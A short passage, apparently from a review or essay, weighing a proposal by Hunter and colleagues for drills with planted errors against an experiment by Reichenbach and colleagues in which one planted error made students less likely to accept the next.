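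Hunter and colleagues only propose the drills, illustrating them with a hypothetical case and leaving future experiments to show whether they are worthwhile. The closest thing to a trial is the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, in which one planted error made students much less likely to accept the next. But the students met the second error within about two hours, whereas staff would have to stay alert for months.
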